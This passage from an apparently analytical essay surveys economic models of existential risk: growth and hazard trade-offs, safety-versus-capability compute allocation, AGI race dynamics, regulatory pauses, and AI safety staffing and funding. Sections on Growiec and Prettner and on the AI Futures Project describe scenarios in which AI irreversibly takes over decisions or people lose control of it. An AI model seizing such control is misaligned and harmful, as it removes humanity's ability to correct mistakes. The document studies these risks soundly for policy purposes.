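Even in the favourable case, progress is slow. If k is 1, γ is 1.5 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, then safety per person eventually grows by 1 percent a year, consumption per person grows by 0.22 percent, and the hazard falls by 0.11 percent. At that rate, the hazard takes over 600 years to halve. If the population stops growing, exponential growth in both kinds of ideas stops too, unless AI systems take over enough of the research.

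Aschenbrenner used history to decide which column describes the real world. Technological risk has grown since 1945, and the share of output spent on safety has probably not fallen. If the exponents are constant, this implies that ε is greater than β. He acknowledged that he had no good data on safety spending. Nobody has measured the hazard over time either, so the argument gives a reason for thinking the scale effect is positive but almost no information about its size.

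In *Securing posterity*, a popular essay in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." Faster growth raises the danger in the coming years, but it makes people rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the idea, the trade may be worthwhile because humanity then spends fewer years at risk.

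### Technology, policy and time spent in danger

Philip Trammell joined Aschenbrenner for a rewritten version, which dropped the two groups of workers and scientists. In the version of December 2024, technology, A, grows at a steady rate and sets the most that people could consume. Society keeps a share x of that potential and gives up the rest for safety, so consumption is A × x. The hazard rate is

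δ = δ̄ × A^a × x^b

The exponent a (α in the paper) measures how much riskier the world becomes as technology advances if policy stays the same. The exponent b (β in the paper) measures how much the hazard changes with the share of potential consumption that people keep. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a = 1 and b = 2 in their simulation, so giving up 10 percent of potential consumption cuts the hazard by 19 percent, and giving up half cuts it by 75 percent.

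If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls to one half and the hazard falls to 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 its original level. The hazard falls in the second case only because b is greater than a. Otherwise, growth could not help, and people could lower the hazard only by becoming steadily poorer.

While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, for the same reason that the best budget in Jones's later model can be zero. The value of life eventually rises enough to justify the first sacrifice, and from then on x, the share of potential consumption that people keep, falls. With γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2 percent a year, in the long run x falls by 1.2 percent a year, consumption grows by 0.8 percent and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent. At that rate, x halves about every 58 years. After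 a few centuries, almost everything the economy could produce goes to safety, although people are still getting richer.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. Indefinite survival is possible only if γ is above 1. The discount rate affects how likely it is, but not whether it is possible.

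All of this is state risk. Its total is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. If technology advanced twice as fast forever and policy at each level stayed the same, the cumulative hazard from today would halve from 0.43 to 0.215, raising the chance of survival from 65 to 81 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that policy would become stricter, since people have more reason to protect a future they expect to be richer.

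Smaller accelerations reduce risk much less. In their example, technology jumps ten years ahead today and then grows as before, which raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A programme that permanently cut the hazard by 2.6 percent would achieve as much. The result is therefore a stronger argument against stagnation than for funding growth over safety work.

Stagnation, which keeps the hazard constant, is fatal in the model, and so is growth that slows too much. If technology grows only as a power of time, t^m, survival requires

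m > (b + γ − 1)/((b − a)(γ − 1))

which is 5 for the simulation's values. (The 2024 version prints a − b in the denominator where its own earlier result implies b − a.)

### The safest rate of growth

Developing a technology can be dangerous in itself. To include this transition risk, which earlier sections called step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the pace of technological progress raised to a power ζ. A faster pace also shortens the time needed to cross a given stretch of technology, so the risk of crossing it is proportional to

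pace^(ζ−1)

If ζ is 0, the danger is pure state risk and doubling the pace halves it. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilization, and drawing the same balls faster doesn't change the chance of drawing that one. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the risk, perhaps because people have less time to check each experiment before starting the next.

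In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk "is typically positive and may easily be high." Below that rate, they say, faster growth improves both consumption and safety, so society doesn't have to choose between them. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes them explaining that the best rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises transition risk, but stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all."

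To see why, suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's pace, a stretch of technology carries a cumulative hazard of s from state risk and q from transition risk. At p times today's pace, the total hazard is s/p + q × p, which is lowest when p is the square root of s/q.

| State risk, s | Transition risk, q | Best pace, relative to today | Catastrophe at today's pace | Catastrophe at the best pace |
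|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.73 | 33% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 33% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 33% | 12% |

The best pace is positive in every row, as the theorem requires, but in the last row it is less than a sixth of today's. A positive best pace rules out permanent stagnation and leaves open whether the world should speed up or slow down. 2PM overlooks this when it tells executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure." Someone who shares Bostrom's view that the danger from AI is mostly in the transition could accept the whole model and still want AI to develop much more slowly.

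The conclusion fails altogether if existing technology is perfectly safe, because stopping would then carry no risk. Few people would claim this of a world with nuclear weapons. The conclusion can also fail if an acceleration is unbalanced. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is the level of dangerous technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time and the divisor represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, a starting hazard of 10 percent a year adds up to 0.2 over all time, and humanity has an 82 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

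That example is probably the most relevant one for AI. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, suggests that the case for faster growth fails if the peak of risk is very high, as it may be for advanced AI. In a model with only state risk, a high peak is a reason to hurry past it. But the post adds that people may be able to flatten the peak by devoting more resources to safety before they reach it. If safety research needs years that money can't replace, as it does when θ is low, slowing dangerous technology while that research continues lowers the peak, an option that uniformly accelerating everything else doesn't offer.

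Early in the model, a temporary boom that raises technology for a year and then fades adds risk without removing any, because humanity still has to live through the same future. Growth shortens the dangerous period only if it makes all later development arrive sooner.

### Can the hazard function bear the weight?

Constant exponents simplify the algebra but require strong assumptions. In Aschenbrenner's original function, a society with no safety goods faces an infinite hazard. Yet he observed that people made almost no effort to prevent existential catastrophes a century or two ago, and they survived. The later function avoids this problem because the hazard is finite when x is 1.

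Under both functions, enough safety spending can also push the hazard as close to zero as society likes. If a hundredth of today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year could never be removed, humanity would last about 100,000 years on average after eliminating the rest, and permanent survival would be impossible. That is far longer than today's hazard would allow, but there would no longer be a sharp division between certain catastrophe and possible survival.

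A single function also combines dangers that may behave differently. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI each have their own exponents, the total hazard is the sum of the three, and in the long run it is determined by whichever danger is hardest to control. If ε is far above β for AI alone, reducing the other two can only delay an existential catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in part by proving more general results that don't depend on these particular formulas. They also admit a drawback of their simple version. In it, risk rises only while society sacrifices nothing for safety, but real governments already spend something on it. A different curve near x = 1 would allow risk and safety spending to rise together, as they did in Aschenbrenner's first model, without changing the long-run outcome. That outcome depends on the curve near x = 0, where people give up nearly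 all of their potential consumption. No society has come close to that point, so evidence about today's safety programmes can't confirm the part of the curve that matters most for survival.

### Who chooses the policy?

Carl Shulman objected that the early draft treats the world as a single decision-maker weighing consumption against danger. Such a decision-maker would not build nuclear arsenals. States build them because they fear each other, and AI companies may take risks for a similar reason, so greater wealth would not necessarily solve the problem.

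Suppose four equal countries each cause a quarter of the hazard and count only the benefit to their own citizens, so that each values safety at a quarter of what it is worth to the world. With the simulation's numbers, and if the value of the future stays about the same, this free-riding means the countries start to make sacrifices roughly 45 years later than a single planner would, and the hazard peaks about 2.5 times as high. After that, the hazard remains about three times what the planner would choose, though it falls at the same long-run rate.

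An arms race can be worse, because a country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. If no country ever gives up anything for safety, x stays at 1 and the hazard grows with technology forever. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) finds that competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, if racing makes them richer. The outcome is still often worse than a planner's. A team with a large lead can sometimes adopt a planner's level of safety and still win, so the size of the lead seems to matter as well as wealth.

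Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of the objection, writing in the abstract of their 2024 working paper that acceleration can raise overall risk if policy failures are "sufficiently extreme." The disagreement is therefore about how badly governments will behave, which can't be determined from a growth model. US spending on asteroid defence, discussed earlier, implied a value of life about a tenth of Jones's, which suggests that policy failures are large even without an arms race.

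David Thorstad raised a separate problem in *High Risk, Low Reward*, where he questioned whether consumption drives existential risk. Consumption contributes to climate change because making goods releases carbon. But engineered viruses and advanced AI are dangerous because of what people know how to do. Buying fewer clothes wouldn't make a laboratory accident less likely, so a model that ties risk to total consumption describes the largest dangers poorly.

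Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their new model is robust to this criticism, and they are mostly right. In the new model, the hazard depends on technology and policy, and consumption matters only because people must give some of it up to obtain safety. This describes a ban on a dangerous experiment well, since society gives up the products that the experiment might have led to.

The change makes the model less useful for practical advice on research. In the first model, society could change which ideas arrived first by moving scientists from consumption to safety, while in the new one, technology follows a single path at a fixed rate and policy only limits how people use it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research, but the simplified model can't show how much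 more.

### When wealth no longer gives people control

In the models above, people keep the power to choose safety as they get richer. Growiec and Prettner consider a future in which people lose that power because AI that can do every economically valuable task better than they can irreversibly takes over the main decisions. Nobody can then use the new wealth to correct a mistake, so we can no longer count on risk to rise and later fall. Humanity must finish any safety work it needs before the takeover.

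The models also differ in the source of growth, which ultimately depends on the number of people in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas Growiec and Prettner expect it to come from the accumulation of computing power and robots, at 20 to 30 percent a year. With 20 percent growth, the hazard in Aschenbrenner's model would double about every nine or ten years if safety stayed constant. Growiec and Prettner use functions in which the hazard rises more slowly, either with the logarithm of consumption or toward a ceiling. A hazard that approaches a positive ceiling still makes extinction certain eventually, but it leaves more time before then, which matters to a planner who discounts the future.

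They ask how much risk such a planner would accept in exchange for this growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. The answer again depends on γ. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and even unlimited consumption can add only so much to a life. With the starting value of 4 used earlier, the highest one-time risk of extinction that unlimited consumption could justify is

1/(1 + 4(γ − 1))

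which is 33 percent when γ is 1.5 and 20 percent when it is 2. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a large enough gain could justify any risk short of certainty.

These percentages understate how hard it is to justify a lasting hazard. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 2 percent a year, even unlimited consumption can't compensate for an added hazard above 1 percent a year. If the discount rate is 0.1 percent, the limit falls to 0.05 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner find that when the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI. This result fails only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

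They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their calculation strongly supports the claim that removing the risk would be worth a great deal. But how much to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which a planner's willingness to pay does not measure.

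## Dividing the same computing power between safety and capability

In the growth models, society gives up consumption to gain safety. An AI company faces a more awkward choice, because the chips it could use to test a model for hidden dangers could also train a stronger and more dangerous one. More computing power can therefore raise or lower risk, depending on how companies divide it and how effectively safety and capability work each use it.

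### When performance erodes safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give each developer two production functions. The developer puts X_p units of computing power into performance and X_s units into safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the AI system and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. Odds of 4 mean an 80 percent chance, because the chance is s/(1 + s). A and B are the productivities of the two kinds of work, and α and β are their output elasticities. The exponent θ is the percentage by which s falls when p rises by 1 percent and the computing power spent on safety stays the same.

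If θ is positive, better systems are harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues call the extra resources needed for safety a "safety tax", which is large when θ is high. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is negative, improving a system also makes it safer. They suggest this might happen where buyers accept only products that are both capable and safe, as with self-driving cars.

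Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

Multiplying both inputs by c therefore multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by c^(α − θβ). The exponent can be negative, so a developer with more of both inputs can be less safe. The table shows the effect of quadrupling computing power, without changing the split, for a developer that starts with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both α and β are 0.5.

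| θ | Odds of avoiding disaster multiply by | Chance of disaster afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 0 | 2 | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33.3% |

The break-even value of θ is α/β, which is 1 in this example. When θ is 2, a developer that quadruples its computing power for performance needs 16 times as much for safety to stay as safe as it was.

Many experiments support the power law for performance, since neural networks tend to improve smoothly with more computing power. There is much less evidence for the power law for safety, and it comes from a few benchmarks. Jensen and colleagues offer no estimate of θ, although the sign of their main result depends on it.

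### What cheaper chips do to a race

Developers may also change the split when chips become cheaper. In the model, each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and everyone suffers if somebody does. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. With two identical developers, more expensive computing power raises safety if and only if θ is above α/β, the same threshold as in the table. (Their introduction states this condition the wrong way round, but their formal claim and algebra are right.)

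The split between safety and performance doesn't overturn the result because developers adjust it according to how safe they already are. When each developer chooses optimally, the ratio of safety to performance spending falls as safety improves. If cheaper chips make developers safer, they move some computing power towards performance, which offsets only part of the improvement. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

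Jones mentioned a chip tax as a way to fund safety research. In this model, the tax itself makes developers safer only if θ is above the threshold. Below the threshold, the tax does harm that the research would have to offset before it could improve safety overall.

If a subsidy for a single developer is large enough, the others can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety without fearing that it will lose. The government can then bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as it likes, unless developers also value performance for its own sake. Smaller subsidies can reduce safety. In an example where one developer is twice as productive as the other and θ is high, halving the price of chips for either of them leaves the world less safe than no subsidy.

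If two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the less worried one is often safer than subsidizing the more worried one. The subsidy gives the less worried developer a lead, which reduces the pressure on it to cut corners, while its rival gives up relatively little safety to catch up.

### Speed, safety and the number of rivals

The effect of more computing power can also depend on how many firms are racing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms with limited resources, where a firm that has R and puts v into speed has R − v left for safety. More speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while more safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. They measure danger by conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds AGI.

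Dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the amount that goes into speed, which raises the conditional risk. A firm that overtakes its rivals keeps the whole prize but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong.

Firms can keep racing to build AGI even when winning has a negative expected value. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and any firm's AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But if the firm drops out and two rivals continue, it still faces the 40 percent risk and can expect −80. If it stays in and wins a third of the time, it can expect 0.6 × 100/3 − 80 = −60. It therefore keeps racing, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

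In the model, firms are in this position when their number exceeds a critical market size. Below that size, building AGI has a positive expected value. Extra resources for each firm bring AGI sooner on either side of the cutoff, but their effect on conditional risk reverses there. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, reports that they may make development safer when there are few firms. The reversal means that they make it more dangerous when there are many.

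Suppose each firm uses 70 units of computing power for speed and 30 for safety, and then each receives 20 more. Conditional risk falls if the firms move to 80 for speed and 40 for safety, but rises if they move to 95 and 25. The first response is plausible for firms with few rivals, because they expect to gain from AGI and want to protect that gain. In a crowded race, each firm knows that its rivals have also become faster, so it may put all 20 new units into speed and move some from safety as well.

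A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. To follow this advice, a regulator would need to know which side of the cutoff the industry is on, and that depends on how the firms value AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Public statements are a poor guide to the firms' views. Some company leaders call for regulation while spending billions on development, as one would expect from firms competing when they would rather not, but they may have other motives.

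### Turning computing power into capability and knowledge

In both of these models, developers choose their split once. Gan follows a company month by month as its computing power grows and its safety knowledge accumulates. At "full speed", the company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

The main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The example begins with an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. The group judges that this "takeoff period" would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. Outside assessors and a government cap on risk would lower the chance to about 40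 percent. If the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan emphasizes that these numbers are judgements and that his scenario doesn't estimate the real risk. His papers and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are working papers.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and grows according to

monthly change in F = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

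where K is the company's total computing power and x is the share in capability research. K doubles every six months. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because stronger models are better at AI research. Halving the research share divides the speed at any given moment by 1.41, but it delays the end by only 4.1 months, because the slower company reaches the later stages with more chips. Without that growth the delay would be 7.5 months.

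Safety knowledge, S, grows according to

monthly change in S = σ × y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

where s is the share of computing power in safety research and σ is the knowledge gained per month at the usual 5 percent share. The learning multiplier, y(s), has a constant half and a square-root half. The constant half stands for what the company learns without dedicated chips, for example by studying models already in use. Raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent quadruples it, which doubles the square-root half, so learning runs at 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 times its usual speed. The next table uses Gan's value for σ, 0.086.

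| Share of computing power in safety | Learning speed | Later hazard removed by a month's work | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 4.2% | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.3% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 9.9% | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 12.1% | 5.4 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 17.0% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% | 2.9 |

In this model, even a company that uses every chip for safety learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual, so time is a more powerful input than computing power.

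This result assumes that capability research speeds up as the company buys more chips, but that safety research depends only on its share of them. After 18 months, the company has eight times as many chips, but a constant 5 percent share still produces knowledge at the original speed. This assumption would be reasonable if safety experiments had to grow in step with the largest models, as in the version of Whitfill and Wu's model where research needs near-frontier experiments. If safety research depended instead on the amount of computing power, with the same square root, learning at a 5 percent share would be 1.9 times as fast by the end.

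The hazard has two parts, and knowledge scales down both:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × monthly change in F] × e^(−S)

The term with h is state risk and the term with k is step risk. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

Gan sets σ by interpreting the AI Futures Project's 40 percent judgement as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power does not grow and safety research keeps its usual share of it. A full-speed takeoff has a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A year of extra knowledge multiplies this by e^(−12 × 0.086) = 0.356, which reduces it to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, because the early model is also slightly dangerous. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. The AI Futures Project did not describe its safety regime as such a pause, so this interpretation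 is Gan's own assumption.

### How productive safety research has to be

Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for both promises to hold:

1. With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so knowledge must cut the hazard by a factor of about 57. That takes ln 57, or 4.05, units of knowledge, which is about 5.8 halvings.
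2. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
3. The company therefore needs at least 17.2 months of research.
4. It has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. It can just succeed if research is 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value.

If productivity is below 0.57, no schedule can keep both promises. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation assigns every chip to safety for the full 30 months, leaving none to advance capability.

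Gan also describes a policy that comes close to this minimum. The company uses all its chips for safety research in the first year and makes no progress in capability. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed path with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 and use the rest for safety. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, and at that value the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Its customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. The policy also relies on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of that knowledge loses its relevance as models grow stronger, the required productivity is 2.2 times the theoretical minimum instead of 1.2 times.

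The 0.57 depends on several choices that a regulator might make differently. If safety research could never take more than 20 percent of the chips, the 5.8 halvings would take about 31 months, so even the fitted productivity would be too low. The 40 percent judgement matters as much. If a year's pause would lower the risk only to 60 percent, the refitted σ is 0.037, and the company would need about 31.5 months with every chip devoted to safety research, again more time than it has.

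Gan finds that the required productivity is the same whether the full-speed risk is 75 or 25 percent, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. If the ceiling stays at 0.0492, lowering the risk to 25 percent reduces the required productivity from 0.57 to about 0.35. The ceiling also depends partly on the model, because Gan chose it so that, at the fitted productivity, a company that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling finishes exactly a year late. Divided among three companies, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each, compared with 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example.

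By the same equations, a pause reduces hazard most at the start of development. Each month of a short pause removes hazard equal to the knowledge gained that month times all the hazard still ahead, but adds the hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start, with the usual safety share, a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. This reduction shrinks as development proceeds, and after month 15.9 a pause increases cumulative hazard, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains.

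A 12-month pause at the start that moves chips from capability research to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Bostrom expects safety research to be more productive once stronger models exist, which is an argument for pausing later. Gan tests this by letting productivity triple over the takeoff period. Pausing at the start is still best unless early knowledge also loses half its value, in which case the best pause begins at month 9.2. Even then, waiting lowers the final probability of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

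### Who should give up the computing power

Chips for safety research have to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares how much taking chips from each source reduces the hazard for the same loss of services to customers. The regulator caps that loss, in the main case at 11.5 percent of the services customers would receive during a full-speed takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth.

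The value of services grows with the square root of the computing power behind them. Customers' share of the chips can therefore fall from 45 to 35.2 percent before they lose 11.5 percent of the value, since √(35.2/45) is 0.885. Moving those chips to safety raises its share from 5 to 14.8 percent and makes learning 1.36 times as fast. If the company also does more of the safety work early, while keeping customers' total loss the same, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. In a version where the full-speed risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The cumulative hazard falls by about half in both versions. Gan tested policies that also slowed capability research, and none reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than one additional percentage point.

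Safety work is more worthwhile early because it protects everything that follows, and because customers get more from each share of the chips later, when models are better and chips more plentiful. In the growth models, people buy more safety as they become richer. Gan gets the opposite pattern partly because the danger in his model ends with the takeoff period, so knowledge gained near the end protects little.

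Taking chips from capability research removes about 25 percent more hazard than taking the same number from customers, because development slows and knowledge has longer to build up. But the delay also costs customers something. Better models arrive later, and so do the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period is over. How much customers lose depends on whether they could use those chips:

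| After the takeoff period | Hazard removed per unit of lost services, chips taken from customers | Chips taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get all the freed chips, 95% of the total | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers stay at 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the first case, the extra computing power should come from customers, and in the second, some should also come from capability research. The answer changes at the point where customers would end up with 63.5 percent of the chips, which would raise the value of their services by 34 percent when development finished.

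A larger safety programme strengthens the case for capability research as the source of computing power, because each chip customers lose matters more to them when they have fewer left. If the regulator allows customers to lose 34.5 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent, capability research is the better source even if customers could use every freed chip.

Capability research is also the better source of chips if it starts with more than about 64 percent of them, because a cut of a given size then causes less delay. Gan argues that this may be true of Anthropic. According to its 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. But the evidence is unclear, because his own table of sources gives paying customers at most 27 to 38 percent. That leaves at least 62 to 73 percent for everything else, and the low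 end of that range is below 64 percent. The remainder also includes safety research and the company's internal use.

All of this assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research. That is often difficult, and some safety research also makes models more capable. In Gan's tests, a fixed safety share chosen in advance performs well when there is no spillover from safety to capability. With spillover, the regulator can't know beforehand what it will give up by requiring that share, so learning more before choosing a rule becomes more valuable.

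### Three companies with the same technology

A single company that obeys a regulator has no reason to rush. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies with this technology racing for commercial leadership. Each chooses a constant share of its chips for capability research, while the safety share stays fixed at 5 percent. In the model, the companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the research share best for the three together, they would finish in 69 months with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

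Requiring every company to put 25 percent of its chips into safety, without slowing the race, would lower the chance only to 53.6 percent, because it would produce less knowledge than a longer period of research. Eighteen months at 25 percent produce 2.5 units of knowledge, compared with 1.6 in the ordinary race. At the usual safety share, 69 months produce 5.9 units.

Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that, under the common rule, a takeoff lasting 69 months leaves capability research with only about 0.06 percent of the chips. Development still finishes because computing power doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over the period. Companies probably wouldn't keep buying chips at that rate while nearly stopping the research that makes the chips more useful. The rule also leaves out foreign rivals, and the one-year lead in the AI Futures Project's example would run out long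 before month 69.

Gan attributes most of the gap in risk between racing and coordination to the prize for arriving first, and the rest to each company's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others. The split depends on which cause he removes first. Removing the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap, while averaging the results of the two orders attributes 65 percent to the prize. He fitted the model by assuming that racing companies put half their chips into capability research, then making the prize important enough to explain that choice. If they race for other reasons, such as an ambition to build AGI, he has overstated the prize's share.

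Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about a company that slows down on its own. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less protection than it would from a rule that binds everyone. If companies published every research finding immediately, none could get ahead, and the effect would be the same as such a rule, but real companies publish late and keep some work private.

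Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, which could lower risk by improving safety work. But it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, so in the model each company gains as much from speeding up as before.

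## Setting the parameters and checking the model

A table in Gan's paper gives the source of each main number in his model. The split of computing power, for example, is his own assumption. He gives safety 5 percent of all computing power, which is 9 percent of the computing power the modeled company uses for capability and safety research together. For comparison, he notes that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026.

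Few modellers document their inputs this well, and every model of this kind needs a similar list:

| Parameter | Usual source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no further spending | Surveys of experts and forecasters | Answers change with the wording |
| Date of the danger | Surveys and forecasts | Estimates differ by decades |
| Mitigable share | Judgement about which dangers the work can reach | Surveys seldom ask for it separately |
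| How fast returns diminish | Research output in other fields | Depends on how one measures output |
| Substitution between people and money | Past prices and quantities | Little data, and none on safety research |
| Yearly loss of value of old work | How long past results stayed useful | The next technology may be different |
| Effort so far | Counts of staff and money | Definitions differ |
| Risk removed per unit of effort | Nothing direct | Everything else depends on it |

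Cook and Corlouer put very wide 90 percent intervals around most of their guesses. Their interval for the exponent on research spending runs from 0.1 to 0.6. A tenfold budget would raise yearly research by 26 percent at the bottom of that range and quadruple it at the top. They were even less sure how existing research affects new work. Under their interval, quadrupling the stock of existing research could cut yearly progress to an eighth or multiply it by four.

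### Borrowing numbers from other fields

The best-known data on returns to research come from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by about 7 percent a year, while density grew by about 35 percent. With the research production function used earlier, we can estimate only the ratio θ/(1 − ψ) from such steady growth, and here it is 35/7, or 5. For the US economy as a whole, their figures imply a ratio of about a third.

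A modeller who borrows one of these numbers must also decide what corresponds to chip density. If chip density corresponds to the inverse of the hazard, 1 percent more researchers each year would cut the hazard by about 5 percent a year. If it corresponds to safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard exponentially, the hazard would fall far faster. We can't determine from the chip data which is right.

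People can count the failures in aviation and disease control. Suppose a regulator doubles its inspections and crashes fall from 2 to 1.7 per million flights. The elasticity of crashes with respect to inspections is then ln(0.85)/ln 2, or −0.23, if nothing else changed, but usually something else did, such as the engines. Aviation is also too optimistic an analogy for existential risk, because crash investigators learn from each disaster how to prevent the next. Disease control suggests a different curve, since vaccination stops an epidemic from spreading only when enough people are vaccinated.

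Surveys could help more if they asked experts how much a larger budget would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is. An expert who puts the risk at 10 percent with today's budget and 9.5 percent with twice that budget implies that the elasticity of risk with respect to the budget is about −0.07. This is still a guess, but it gives a value for the parameter the model requires.

### Counting people and money

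*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found 500 full-time-equivalent staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. *Safety Research & Resources*, which draws on the same data, gives about 600 technical staff at 68 organisations, for a total of about 1,100. It puts yearly growth at 21 percent for technical work and 30 percent for non-technical work. The count, from September 2025, includes organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it. A commenter on the analysis objected that it probably missed dozens of organisations doing at least some work on AI safety.

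For money, the most recent source is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a funding platform.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
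| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Sum | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

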